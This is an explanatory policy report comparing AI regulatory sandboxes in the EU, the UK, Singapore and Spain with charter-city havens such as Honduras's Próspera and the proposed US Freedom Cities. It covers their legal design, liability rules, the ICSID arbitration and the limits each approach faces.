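# Government AI regulatory sandboxes and the charter-city alternative

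## What a regulatory sandbox is and how a charter-city zone differs

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited programme in which a public authority lets firms test a product under adjusted rules, or with official guidance or testing help. Several governments now run sandboxes for artificial intelligence (AI), partly because AI products tend not to fit laws that assume a human professional is doing the work. A charter city is a more drastic response to the same problem. It is a new city with legal authority to write and administer many of its own rules, often managed by a private developer, and its exemption from national law has no planned end date. A charter city or similar zone would be a haven for AI companies if it were designed to give them a lasting exemption from ordinary national regulation.

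### Where the sandbox came from and what the word covers

The idea comes from British financial regulation. According to the OECD's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the UK Financial Conduct Authority pioneered the first one in 2015, for financial-technology firms. By 2023 there were about a hundred sandboxes around the world, in finance, data protection and other fields. (The OECD is an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich democracies.)

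A firm applies to a sandbox with a product that existing law forbids or treats unclearly. If the regulator accepts the application, the two agree on a trial, usually lasting no more than six months. The regulator waives certain legal provisions or compliance steps and gives legal advice specific to the project. It receives the trial data and can judge whether the law still suits the technology. The OECD found that the regulator often then amends a rule or issues guidance on how to interpret it, so firms outside the sandbox benefit too.

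That description combines waivers, guidance and testing help, which AI programmes often offer separately. Suppose a company has software that reads chest X-rays, in a country where a radiologist must sign every report. With a waiver, the health regulator exempts the company from the signature rule in three named clinics for a year. With guidance, the rule still applies, and the regulator's staff help the company work out how to comply. With testing help, the authority supplies methods, data or outside testers, and the company learns how often its software misses a tumour. The law does not change and may not come up. Utah relies mainly on waivers, the European Union mainly on guidance and Singapore largely on testing.

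People who argue about sandboxes are often thinking of different items on this list. Someone who fears that a sandbox will expose patients to unlawful products is thinking of waivers, and that fear hardly applies to a programme that only gives advice. But advice doesn't help a firm whose product the law prohibits.

The OECD also warned that uneven standards between sandboxes could lead firms to shop around for the most lenient one. Regulators see this as a design flaw, whereas attracting such firms is close to being a charter city's business model.

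### Economic zones and charter cities

A special economic zone is an area inside a country where easier rules, usually on tax, customs or business, replace some national ones. Heather Sullivan's *You want to live in a Freedom City?* (Good Authority, 2025) distinguishes such zones from charter cities by who governs them. When Honduras began its charter-city experiment, it had nearly 70 export-processing zones, the oldest dating from 1976, and Honduran law applied in all of them. A charter city moves governance away from the host state.

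Backers tend to blur the distinction between charter cities and ordinary special economic zones (SEZs). Próspera ZEDE, the Honduran charter city's official gazette, describes the city as an SEZ like many others. Titus Gebel, who helped to start the project, told fDi Intelligence, a magazine on foreign investment, that private cities are "next-level SEZs". The label matters because tax concessions are ordinary politics, but transferring courts and lawmaking raises the question of sovereignty, which has twice brought down the Honduran scheme.

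### Próspera

Honduras's first attempt was a 2011 law for "Special Development Regions". The American economist Paul Romer, known for a TED talk on charter cities, advised the government on it. The Supreme Court struck the law down in October 2012 for placing territory outside state control. Two months later Congress removed four of the judges responsible, which Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an account hostile to the zones, calls a technical coup. In January 2013 Congress amended the constitution to permit Employment and Economic Development Zones (ZEDEs, from their Spanish initials), and it passed an enabling law that September. The reconstituted court upheld both in 2014.

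Próspera, founded by the Venezuelan-born fund manager Erick Brimen, joined the regime in December 2017, when the national committee overseeing the zones certified its first parcel of land. CSIS's *Engines of Prosperity*, a sympathetic paper from a Washington think tank, puts the site at 1,000 acres, two-thirds on the Caribbean island of Roatán and the rest on the mainland opposite. Honduran criminal law still applies there, but the zone has its own civil and commercial law, taxes and dispute resolution. The developer's appointees hold enough seats on the governing council to block a decision.

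The way Próspera regulates business would matter most to an AI company. Próspera tells prospective residents that a firm may adopt another country's rules for its industry or propose its own. A construction policy from Próspera ZEDE (2025) also lets a builder choose between following Roatán's building rules and working strictly under "enhanced liability". Good Authority adds that firms must buy regulatory insurance, which combines liability cover with bonds against employee misconduct. No equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews treatments before clinics sell them, so if anyone checks the risk beforehand, it is presumably the insurer. Clinics there have sold gene therapies unavailable in the United States, one of them for about $25,000.

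Xiomara Castro then won the presidency after campaigning against the zones, and in April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to abolish them. Papers from the arbitration at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, list one decree to remove the zones from the constitution, published on 21 April, and another repealing the ZEDE law, published on 26 April. Congress never ratified the constitutional change, but in September 2024 the Supreme Court made ratification unnecessary by annulling the 2013 amendments themselves.

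Próspera ZEDE carried on, and it claims that the repeal left its rights intact. It cites acquired rights under the Honduran constitution, the free-trade agreement between Central America and the United States, and an investment treaty with Kuwait. It also relies on a "legal stability agreement", a contract in which the zone's administrator promised investors that the rules would not change. Deloitte, the accounting firm, interprets the law as allowing such agreements to guarantee at least ten years of transition after a repeal, while Próspera argues for up to 50 years. According to Próspera's timeline, the zone's technical secretary, Jorge Colindres, determined a month after the 2024 ruling that it could keep operating.

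At the end of 2022, the developer filed a claim against Honduras at ICSID for around $11 billion in damages, roughly a third of the country's annual output. The tribunal has since rejected Honduras's argument that the company should have gone through Honduran courts first. Honduras Próspera's *Claimants’ Memorial on the Merits* (2025) sets out the developer's full argument. The Republic of Honduras' *Respondent's Request for Bifurcation* (2026), filed in reply in January, asks the tribunal to split the case into stages. The case was still open in May, when ICSID's *Procedural Order No 7* (2026) invited outsiders to apply to make submissions.

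Under President Nasry Asfura, the government has softened its position without restoring the law. Castro's government withdrew Honduras from ICSID in 2024. Asfura signed the convention again in March, despite objections from civil-society and Indigenous groups (IISD, *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims*, 2026), and ICSID (2026) recorded the ratification on 17 July. According to Pineda's *Próspera* (2026), the economic development secretary signed an agreement with Colindres that same day, recognising the zone as an intermediary with international investors. This source is an opposition editorial for the broadcaster Radio Progreso, so its account needs some caution, at least on how much the agreement concedes.

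In the autumn, however, the head of Honduras's anti-corruption council called for talks on the zones in line with the Supreme Court's ruling (Ortega, 2026, *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para resolver situación de las Zede*, 18 September). Within days, the state's legal office had filed a complaint against two people linked to Próspera, and Próspera responded by proposing talks, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026), a guide for foreign investors, describes the zones as "legally void". Próspera therefore ends 2026 operating and in dialogue with the president's government, but without a legal basis that the Supreme Court accepts.

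The zone is also small. In April 2025 Good Authority put it at around 2,000 residents and e-residents, many of whom had paid for the option of living there or registering a business remotely, so the number who live there must be smaller.

### Freedom Cities in the United States

During his 2023 campaign, Donald Trump proposed building up to ten "Freedom Cities" on federal land. Good Authority reported in April 2025 that after he returned to office, a lobbying group called the Freedom Cities Coalition and others, including representatives of Próspera, drafted legislation and met with administration officials.

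Backers have suggested three legal routes. In an interstate compact, two or more states would set aside land and agree on common rules for it, and Congress would consent, giving the compact the force of federal law. In a federal enclave, Congress has the exclusive power to make laws for a piece of land, as it does on many military bases, and most new state laws do not apply there. An executive order would be by far the fastest route but also the weakest. A president can tell agencies how to use discretion they already have but cannot suspend a statute, and the next president can revoke the order.

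The Charter Cities Institute, a non-profit that promotes such projects, prefers an ordinary federal statute. *Freedom Cities*, a 2025 paper by its executive director, Lutter, asks Congress to let agency heads waive or speed up their own regulations inside the new cities and to exempt building there from federal environmental review. Private landowners could opt in, municipalities could vote to join, and a White House task force would choose sites and track results. Lutter estimates that ten cities would draw $94–99 billion in investment over four years and create 768,000–783,000 jobs.

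The jobs figure counts indirect employment twice. Lutter derives 300,000 construction jobs and 155,000 energy jobs from ratios that, by the paper's own description, already include indirect employment. The paper then lists all 455,000 as direct jobs and adds half as many again for indirect ones. The forecast also assumes ten small nuclear reactors within the four years.

The proposal seems to have made little progress since. As of early December 2026, there is no known Freedom City or statute that would permit one.

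### Has either one attracted AI developers?

Próspera has courted AI business, but there is no independent evidence that anyone develops AI models there, and most of the available information is the zone's own marketing. In its May 2026 newsletter, Próspera (2026) announced that it was "exploring" an AI agent sandbox, in which software agents could incorporate companies, pay taxes and gradually acquire some legal personality. It had demonstrated the tools at a town hall, and Brimen had pitched the zone at a summit on sovereign AI in El Salvador. The sales page, Próspera's *A jurisdiction for AI agents*, lists company formation as the only function open so far. This service is for people who use AI agents and doesn't affect where a laboratory trains a model.

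Data centres are more closely related to AI. Pineda objects that Próspera will promote them, along with energy and tourism projects, at its mainland site in La Ceiba without first consulting the Garífuna, the Afro-Indigenous people whose territory it is. It is unclear whether anyone has committed money to a data centre there. The zone's more definite commercial news in 2026 was a biotechnology partnership with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA, described in La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026).

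The Freedom Cities plan treats AI mainly as an industry to attract. Lutter wants cheap nuclear power for data centres, a 30% research tax credit for AI and other industries, and a technology hub in San Francisco's Presidio park. The aim is to relieve AI companies of building permits and tax, and the plan hardly addresses rules about AI itself.

### The two designs compared

| | Regulatory sandbox | Charter-city zone |
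|---|---|---|
| Who grants relief | The authority that enforces the rule, one firm at a time | A national law creates the zone; after that the zone's council, or the firm itself, selects the rules |
| Which rules | Named provisions, or none where the programme offers only guidance or testing | Most tax, civil, commercial and industry rules; in Próspera, criminal law stays national |
| For how long | Months, sometimes with an extension | Open-ended; Próspera claims up to 50 years |
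| Who is liable | Usually the firm, on the programme's terms | The firm, with compulsory insurance and private arbitration |
| Who can end it | The authority, by an administrative decision | The legislature or the highest court, after which investors may claim damages |
| What the public learns | The regulator sees the trial data and may publish guidance or change the rule | The zone's rules, in an online gazette; no public regulator reviews the products first |

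Lutter's version of the Freedom City has features of both a regulatory sandbox and a charter-city zone. The agencies that enforce the rules would grant waivers at their discretion, and a federal task force would use the results to inform wider reform. Waivers of procurement and hiring rules would be temporary and under direct federal oversight, as in a sandbox.

### The case for havens

A firm deciding where to build a laboratory or data centre needs to know which rules will hold for the next ten or twenty years. A sandbox cannot provide that certainty. Its regulatory relief runs out in months, and an official can withdraw it sooner if the trial goes badly or the minister changes. That is enough for a pilot but a poor basis for borrowing money. The regulator also admits firms one by one, which favours those that are good at applications. A zone offers every firm inside it the same terms and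 is designed to make those terms hard to change. Próspera, for example, advertises taxes and regulations that are "contractually guaranteed and immutable".

The other half of the case concerns knowledge. Nobody yet knows which rules for AI are good ones, and a regulator who runs a sandbox can test only the departures that the regulator has thought to allow. If several jurisdictions write different rules and compete for firms and residents, people can compare results and copy what works. Próspera takes this further by letting firms with different rulebooks operate side by side in one town. In poor countries there is a more basic point too. Gebel told fDi Intelligence that hotel companies had stayed away from Roatán partly because Honduras had no functioning court system for matters such as labour disputes, and a zone can import one. (This carries less weight in the countries where most AI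 companies are, which have working courts.)

None of the backers cited here makes this argument against sandboxes by name. Lutter proposes sandboxes for biotechnology, drones and energy inside the Freedom Cities, and Próspera uses the word for its own AI project. The objection is a fairly direct inference from how the zones work, because anyone who thought six months of relief was enough would have no reason to build a city.

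### Growth, reversal and the reach of market rules

Economic zones have a mixed record on growth. Shenzhen, which China opened as a special economic zone in 1980, became one of the world's great manufacturing cities. Honduras had run export zones for 35 years by 2011 but was still poor enough that its leaders wanted something more radical. Lutter concedes that Opportunity Zones, an American scheme of local tax breaks, had attracted about $48 billion by 2020, less than their designers hoped. The charter cities have done no better so far. Romer, who originally proposed the idea, now says that Próspera is "not even close to what anybody would recommend" as a development model. Good Authority reports that Ciudad Morazán, a second Honduran zone, planned for 9,000 residents and had 200 in 2023. Such small populations also weaken the argument from discovery, because a few hundred or even a couple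 of thousand people who chose to join a zone cannot show much about how a set of AI rules would work for a whole country.

The Honduran reversal is more damaging because it undermines the main selling point, predictable rules. Próspera had a constitutional amendment, an enabling law, a favourable Supreme Court ruling and a stability contract, about as much legal protection as a state can give. It lost the first three within seven years of opening. Backers can fairly answer that the zone is still operating and that an $11 billion claim makes any government hesitate to close it. But arbitration mainly offers a winner money, and a firm that moved to Roatán for predictable rules has spent more than four years without knowing whether those rules are valid. This problem may be general. The longer and broader an exemption is, the more it looks like a surrender of sovereignty and the more an opposition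 party stands to gain by promising to end it, whereas a six-month waiver for one company rarely becomes an election issue.

The most serious limit on a haven for AI is that companies must follow the rules of the markets where they sell. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established, as well as providers and deployers outside the EU when the system's output is used inside it. A company in Próspera that sold hiring software to a bank in Madrid would have the same duties under the Act as a competitor in Munich. Gene therapy avoids this problem because patients fly to the clinic and receive treatment under local rules, whereas most AI products are delivered over a network to customers whose own governments regulate what they buy.

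A developer would also gain little by moving only its research. The same article exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, so laboratory research in Paris is already as free of the Act as it would be in Roatán. If the developer later sold a general-purpose model in Europe, it would still have to document how it had trained the model. The main benefits a haven can offer an AI company are relief from local burdens such as tax, building permits, power supply and labour law, and freedom in what it sells to customers inside the zone. In Próspera, those customers are at most about 2,000 people and the companies registered there.

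## The European Union's sandboxes under Article 57 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires every member state to provide at least one AI regulatory sandbox. Most of the Act's rules apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those used in a listed sensitive area, such as hiring or credit scoring, or in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Before selling one, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's standards, such as those for accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The sandboxes are mainly meant to help companies prepare for that check.

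The EU uses sandboxes in an unusual way. Financial sandboxes were developed for new products that older rules did not fit. Ahern (2025) points out in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that, for AI, the EU wrote a new law and attached the sandbox to it. Legislators have little reason to suspend rules they have just written, and the EU's sandboxes suspend very few.

### From application to exit report

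A start-up with software that ranks job applicants could apply to its national authority to join a sandbox, alone or with an employer that wants to use the product. The Commission has to set the detailed rules in an implementing regulation, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58* lists what that regulation must guarantee. For example, authorities will have to answer applications within three months, and small firms will pay nothing except exceptional costs. Participation is voluntary and, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) notes, Article 57 does not limit it to high-risk systems.

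Under the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the start-up and the authority next agree a sandbox plan that sets out the objectives, methods, conditions and timetable. The start-up might then run its software on several thousand old applications while the authority's staff check whether it ranks women below equally qualified men. The authority also advises on what the Act requires and how to meet it. Because the software processes personal data, the data protection authority helps supervise. If a test reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the start-up must reduce it. If it cannot, the authority may suspend the testing or end the start-up's participation, and must inform the AI Office, the Commission department that helps to enforce the Act.

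When the project ends, the authority writes an exit report on what the participants did and learned. On request, it also gives the company written proof of the activities completed successfully. The company may use both documents in its conformity assessment. Market surveillance authorities (which police products on sale) and notified bodies (independent organisations that certify some products) must take them "positively into account" and speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". But neither document certifies that the system complies with the Act. Ahern contrasts them with harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies are drafting for the Act. A company that follows those standards gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must treat its system as compliant unless they can show otherwise.

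The documents would save the hiring start-up little time, because providers of hiring software assess their own products under the Act and don't need an outside certifier. The exit report would help mainly if an inspector later questioned the product. It could matter more for a facial recognition system or a medical device, which a notified body may have to approve. Nobody can measure the time saved yet, because the high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

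### Protection from fines, but not from claims

Under Article 57(12), participants remain liable under EU and national liability law for any damage their experiments cause to third parties. But authorities may not impose administrative fines on a prospective provider for breaching the AI Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This exemption from fines extends to other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance.

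So if the start-up tried its software in a real recruitment round and unlawfully screened someone out, that person could still sue. The authority could stop the test, and Ahern adds that the company could still face a formal finding that it had broken the law. It would escape only the fine, and not even that if it had ignored the plan.

The immunity's practical value is uncertain. Most of the Act's duties begin when a company puts its system on the market, and sandbox testing comes before that. Ahern accepts that one could read the Act as not imposing those duties inside the sandbox, but thinks they probably still apply, because an immunity from fines implies that breaches are possible. If the duties don't apply, the immunity would matter mostly for data protection law, which applies as soon as a company processes personal data, even in a laboratory. Article 57 also requires authorities to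 use their existing legal discretion to support innovation. This allows gentler enforcement, but not waivers like those Utah grants.

### Personal data and tests on real people

Article 59 contains the nearest thing to a true exemption. Data protection law normally restricts companies from reusing personal data collected for another purpose. Inside a sandbox, a company may reuse such data to develop a system that serves a substantial public interest in fields such as public health, transport, energy or public administration, provided that anonymised or synthetic data would not be sufficient. Hiring software would probably not qualify, and Ahern suspects that the conditions are burdensome enough to deter companies whose systems would.

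A sandbox project can include tests in real-world conditions, for example with actual job applicants or patients. A test that meets the legal requirements does not count as placing the system on the market, so a company can run it before completing a conformity assessment. The authority and the company must agree on specific safeguards for the test.

Companies can also test high-risk systems on real people outside any sandbox. *Article 60* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a real-world testing plan. A test may last six months and be extended once for another six, and participants normally have to give informed consent. Until 2026 this route was open only to systems in the listed sensitive areas, but the amended article also covers AI in products such as toys and medical devices. The new *Article 60a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers vehicles, aircraft and other products that mostly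 follow their own safety laws instead of the AI Act. A member state may allow real-world tests of AI in these products once it has adopted a framework for them and notified the Commission.

These routes compete with the sandbox. A confident company can use them to test its product without an official closely involved, but it gets no guidance, exit report or immunity under paragraph 12.

### The 2026 amendments and the Union-level sandbox

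*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the deadline for national sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. It also postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Under the original timetable, the sandboxes and the requirements for sensitive areas were due on the same day, so a government could meet its deadline and still give companies no time to prepare. There are now four months between the two dates. If authorities take three months to answer applications, a company that applies on the first day of a sandbox that opens on the deadline will have about a month of testing before the requirements apply.

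The same regulation allows the AI Office to run a Union-level sandbox for the AI systems it supervises. These include systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, and systems built on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, when the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the system. A chatbot from the company that trained its underlying model would therefore be eligible, while a start-up's tutoring app built on that model would belong in a national sandbox. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office's exclusive powers do not cover regulated products, some high-risk uses, or systems for law enforcement, border management, financial institutions and the courts.

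Small companies and "small mid-caps" get priority access. The law firm Steptoe describes small mid-caps as firms with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. This priority does not fit the sandbox's scope well, because few companies of that size train their own general-purpose models or run a very large platform.

The Union-level sandbox is for AI systems, so it covers frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability) only as parts of those systems. The Commission supervises models under separate provisions, which became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). A frontier developer could enter a product in the sandbox, such as an agent that books travel, and the AI Office would presumably learn something about the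 model inside it. But Article 57 has no procedure for testing a model alone. Developers have little need for one before release, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research or prototyping.

It is also unclear when this sandbox will open. According to the Council of the EU's summary, the Commission originally proposed that the AI Office set one up from 2028. The final text allows the office to do so but does not require it or set a date.

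### Spain's pilot and the slow start elsewhere

Spain moved first, inviting applications for a pilot between late December 2024 and 30 January 2025. It received 44 and accepted 12, and testing began on 3 April. Spain's data protection and medicines agencies take part. Ahern describes a mix of high-risk systems, chosen so that the regulator would learn about many sectors. They include a credit-risk tool, software that transcribes emergency calls, facial recognition, digital age verification, a program that checks candidates against job requirements, an early-warning system for incidents in crowds, and an automated telephone service that monitors patients.

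The pilot's main public product is a set of guidelines on complying with the Act. According to *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for the European Parliament's research service, the pilot enabled Spain's AI agency, AESIA, to publish them in December 2025. They are useful to companies that never entered the sandbox. The results for the 12 systems may never become public, because an authority may publish an exit report only if the company agrees.

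Marcelin also gives the usual count of progress across the EU, which is Ahern's from June 2025. Only Spain had a working sandbox. Five states (Croatia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) were building one, four had declared an intention to, and 16, including France, Germany and Italy, had announced no plans. The figures add up to 26 because Greece is missing from the lists. Of the ten countries that had a sandbox, were building one or had declared an intention to, all but Croatia and Finland had already run a sandbox for financial technology.

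Nobody seems to have published a newer count. Shaping Tomorrow's foresight briefing *The Empty Sandbox* (July 2026) repeated the old numbers and listed the AI Office's public register of sandboxes as still to come. Some countries have probably made progress since the old count. Finland, for instance, planned to have its rules in force by February 2026. The count is therefore good evidence that the sandboxes started slowly, but it doesn't reliably show how many are open now.

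The Commission has been slow as well. It drafted the implementing regulation in late 2025 and invited comments until 13 January 2026 (European Commission, *Regulatory Sandboxes*). The European Data Protection Supervisor was still commenting on a draft in March (EDPS 2026), and Shaping Tomorrow listed adoption as pending in July. As of early December, there is no sign of an adopted version. Until the regulation is adopted, the three-month limit and the other guarantees in Article 58 remain instructions to the Commission, and each country has to design its sandbox without common rules.

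### Capacity, coordination and shopping around

Ahern groups the difficulties under capacity, coordination and attractiveness to providers. Capacity is the most basic. A national authority needs staff who understand machine learning, product safety and fundamental rights, and financial sandboxes have already taken up a great deal of officials' time. Article 57 requires governments to provide sufficient resources, lets several countries share a sandbox and allows the Commission to supply technical support and tools. But it provides no budget, and in mid-2025 Ahern found no sign that any country was planning a joint sandbox. The EU's own resources are limited too. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people just before Brussels gained the power to demand access to frontier models. A Union-level sandbox would probably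 need some of the same people.

Coordination matters because 27 authorities could interpret the Act differently. Ahern and Marcelin both worry that companies will choose the least stringent sandbox. The Act addresses these problems mainly through mutual recognition. Under Article 58, the implementing regulation must ensure that participation in any national sandbox has the same legal effects across the Union. The AI Board, where member states are represented, is also supposed to keep practice consistent, and authorities must publish annual reports or summaries of them.

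Mutual recognition could make the problem worse. It stops a country from discounting an exit report merely because it is foreign, but a company gains more from finding a lenient authority if every other country has to honour the result. The scope for leniency is limited because every national sandbox applies the same Act and none can waive its requirements, so companies would mostly be looking for speed, expert staff and a favourable interpretation of the Act. Such an interpretation is still valuable because a company that follows it in good faith is safe from fines, at least for what it does in the sandbox.

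On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed a Council recommendation on sandboxes in all fields, including AI. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), the recommendation encourages governments to set clear conditions on eligibility, liability and confidentiality, make cross-border sandboxes easier, and have procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm. It also accepts that a sandbox can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's September proposal for the recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The recommendation may well make national programmes more alike, but it is not binding and cannot add an exemption to the AI Act.

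### Will companies want to join?

Ahern doubts that companies will join the sandboxes in large numbers. A participant may have to show its algorithms and trade secrets to officials who also deal with its competitors, and if the authority halts the test over a serious flaw, it informs the AI Office. In return, the company gets no relaxation of the rules and no certificate. A large firm can hire lawyers and private testers instead, or follow the harmonised standards once they are ready. Smaller firms can take simple questions to the AI Office's help desk.

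In exchange, authorities must keep participants' information confidential, a duty that Spain's rules make permanent, and small firms get free advice from the regulator that may later inspect them. For a start-up without a compliance department, that advice is probably worth more than the immunity from fines. Spain received 44 applications for 12 places, which suggests there is demand, at least when the EU has only one such sandbox.

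Some scholars whom Ahern cites would go further and link the exit report to a presumption of conformity, which would spare companies from proving the same things twice. The objection is that a company could then present a short supervised trial as proof that its product was safe. Luxembourg plans a compromise in which its sandbox gives "an assurance of compliance" and notified bodies provide the official certification.

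### People exposed to the tests

The main protections for people affected by a test are the agreed safeguards, informed consent in real-world trials and the authority's power to stop it. The Act's prohibitions, such as the ban on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent, also apply in real-world testing.

Protection is weaker for compensation, because although paragraph 12 preserves the right to claim damages, an injured person still has to prove the case, and a start-up may not have the money to pay. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, which leaves claimants more dependent on existing law. Ahern suggests requiring participants to carry insurance that covers third parties, and Próspera already requires its firms to be insured. Article 57 does not mention insurance, but the Commission could still require it in the implementing regulation,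 which has to set the terms for participants.

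## The United Kingdom's and Singapore's sandboxes

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute under which to set up a sandbox. The rules that delay AI products there are mostly older ones written for radiologists, solicitors or planning officers. British sandboxes have therefore stayed close to the original financial model, in which one regulator deals with obstacles in its own sector. Since October 2025 the government has wanted to go further and suspend such rules across the economy. Singapore has few binding AI rules to suspend, and its sandbox helps companies test their products.

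### The financial sandbox and its effect on fundraising

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed its sandbox in 2015 and opened it to applicants in 2016. A firm with a new payments app, for example, could get advice on how the rules applied, a waiver of one of the FCA's own rules, or a licence restricted to the trial. The sandbox relaxed less than people often suppose, because the FCA could not waive an Act of Parliament.

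The most careful study of the FCA sandbox's effects is *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, a 2020 Bank for International Settlements working paper by Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues. Because the FCA admitted firms in successive groups, the economists could compare firms that had entered with firms that had not, including some that would enter later. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital than the comparison firms, and their chance of raising any capital rose by about half.

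Selection makes the sandbox's effect hard to measure, because the FCA chose firms that were innovative and ready to test, and investors look for much the same qualities. Comparing early entrants with later ones helps, because both groups met the same criteria, but a firm may also apply just when it is preparing to raise money. If the sandbox does help firms raise money, the reason may be the regulator's apparent endorsement more than any relaxed rule. In that case, some of the money would probably otherwise have gone to similar firms that the FCA had turned down, and the advantage would shrink if the FCA admitted everyone.

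The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) relies on much larger figures in its call for evidence, *AI Growth Lab* (2025). It expects companies in its proposed AI sandbox to receive 6.6 times more investment than they would otherwise. It also credits the FCA's innovation programme, which includes the sandbox, with getting products to market 40% faster than standard authorisation. Both figures come from the OECD's 2023 report. Simply comparing firms that a regulator picked with firms it didn't could produce a multiple like 6.6 even if the sandbox did nothing, so the 15% estimate is a much safer guide. DSIT also cites the FCA programme as evidence for sandboxes that modify statutes, which the FCA's sandbox could not do.

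### The AI Growth Lab proposal

The AI Growth Lab would let ministers temporarily modify or disapply rules for named companies in any sector where a rule blocks a useful AI product. DSIT's most developed example is medical imaging. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations create three legally accountable roles that only registered health professionals can fill. Their tasks include interpreting the scan. An AI system cannot hold a professional registration, so it may flag an abnormality or draft a report but may not issue the report alone. A pilot could lift the registration requirement for a validated system.

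Other examples include delivery robots, which are subject to pavement and road laws dating as far back as 1835, and software that helps planning officers work through environmental assessments. DSIT also mentions financial advisers, who must be able to explain a recommendation and so cannot lawfully pass on the output of a model they don't understand.

The waiver would first need an Act of Parliament giving ministers the power to create sandboxes. Ministers would then set up each sandbox through secondary legislation that names the rules to be modified. Parliament can normally accept or reject secondary legislation but not amend it. Each participating firm would get a licence with its own safeguards, monitoring and restrictions, and the Lab could end a pilot at any time.

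If a pilot went well, ministers could make the change permanent for every business, again by secondary legislation. This is the most ambitious part of the plan. It would spare companies from having to withdraw a working product when a temporary waiver expires.

DSIT offered two versions of the Lab. In one, central government would run a single Lab, with sector regulators on an oversight committee. Companies would have one place to apply, and the Lab could draw on the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. In the other, a lead regulator would run each sandbox, and other regulators would join when a product also fell under their authority. The central version suits a product such as a general office agent, which no single regulator oversees. But it would put a department whose aim is growth in charge of relaxing rules that regulators have to enforce, and the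 regulators may understand the dangers better.

The UK's approach overlaps slightly with the zones that charter-city advocates want. DSIT plans to explore "place-based" sandboxes alongside the AI Growth Zones. Developers could test robots and other physical AI systems in these sandboxes and might get access to public computing power. Unlike Próspera, the sandboxes would remain under national law, and any exemption would be temporary and specific. The government would also need to work with the devolved administrations where they control the rules, as they do for planning.

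### What the government says it will not relax

Legislation would list "red lines", rules that no sandbox could relax. DSIT intended these to include consumer protections, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. It also said that sandboxes would not affect people's existing routes to redress in contract, tort and consumer law.

Intellectual property is the clearest of these. In May 2026, the business minister Blair McDougall was asked whether a sandbox could suspend copyright and similar rights, and he replied that the powers were not intended to apply to them (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The position on safety is less clear. In a House of Lords exchange in March, the Liberal Democrat Earl Russell asked the minister, Baroness Lloyd, to confirm that safety obligations could never be modified. She made the weaker promise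 that "robust safeguards" would protect safety (Hansard, 2026).

She may have had little choice, because a red line around every safety provision would rule out the government's own leading example, which would modify radiation regulations that exist to protect patients. The government presumably means that the level of protection must not fall, even if the rule that now secures it is lifted. That is a reasonable position, but it requires someone to judge in advance whether the software is as safe as the radiologist, a judgment that a ban on changing safety law would make unnecessary.

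### The advisory lab and the missing bill

On 8 June 2026 the government launched a more modest version, beginning with legal services. Legal requirements stay the same and taking part does not count as approval, according to the UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*. The participating bodies are the Solicitors Regulation Authority, the Council for Licensed Conveyancers, the Legal Services Board, which oversees the first two, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law.

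The lab gives companies a single entry point to all the regulators involved. Without it, a company building a tool that reads property sale documents might have to ask the conveyancing regulator about client confidentiality and the Information Commissioner about personal data, then reconcile the answers. According to the Law Gazette, participation is free and should last up to nine months. Applications closed on 27 September, and the UK government's *AI Growth Lab* listing scheduled the work to start in early November and the scheme to close in July 2027. According to the listing, the scheme offers no funding, safe harbour or "letters of comfort", in which a regulator says it does not expect to take action. A participant that follows the advice therefore has less formal protection than one in an EU sandbox, where good-faith compliance with guidance can prevent a fine.

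Advice may still be enough for some firms. The application pack includes a case study of Garfield Law, an AI-driven law firm that the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised in 2025, before the lab existed and without a change in the law. If existing rules allow that, some of the barriers companies report are probably doubts about what the rules mean. The lab is also supposed to find unintended barriers in the regulators' own rules, which those regulators can often change themselves.

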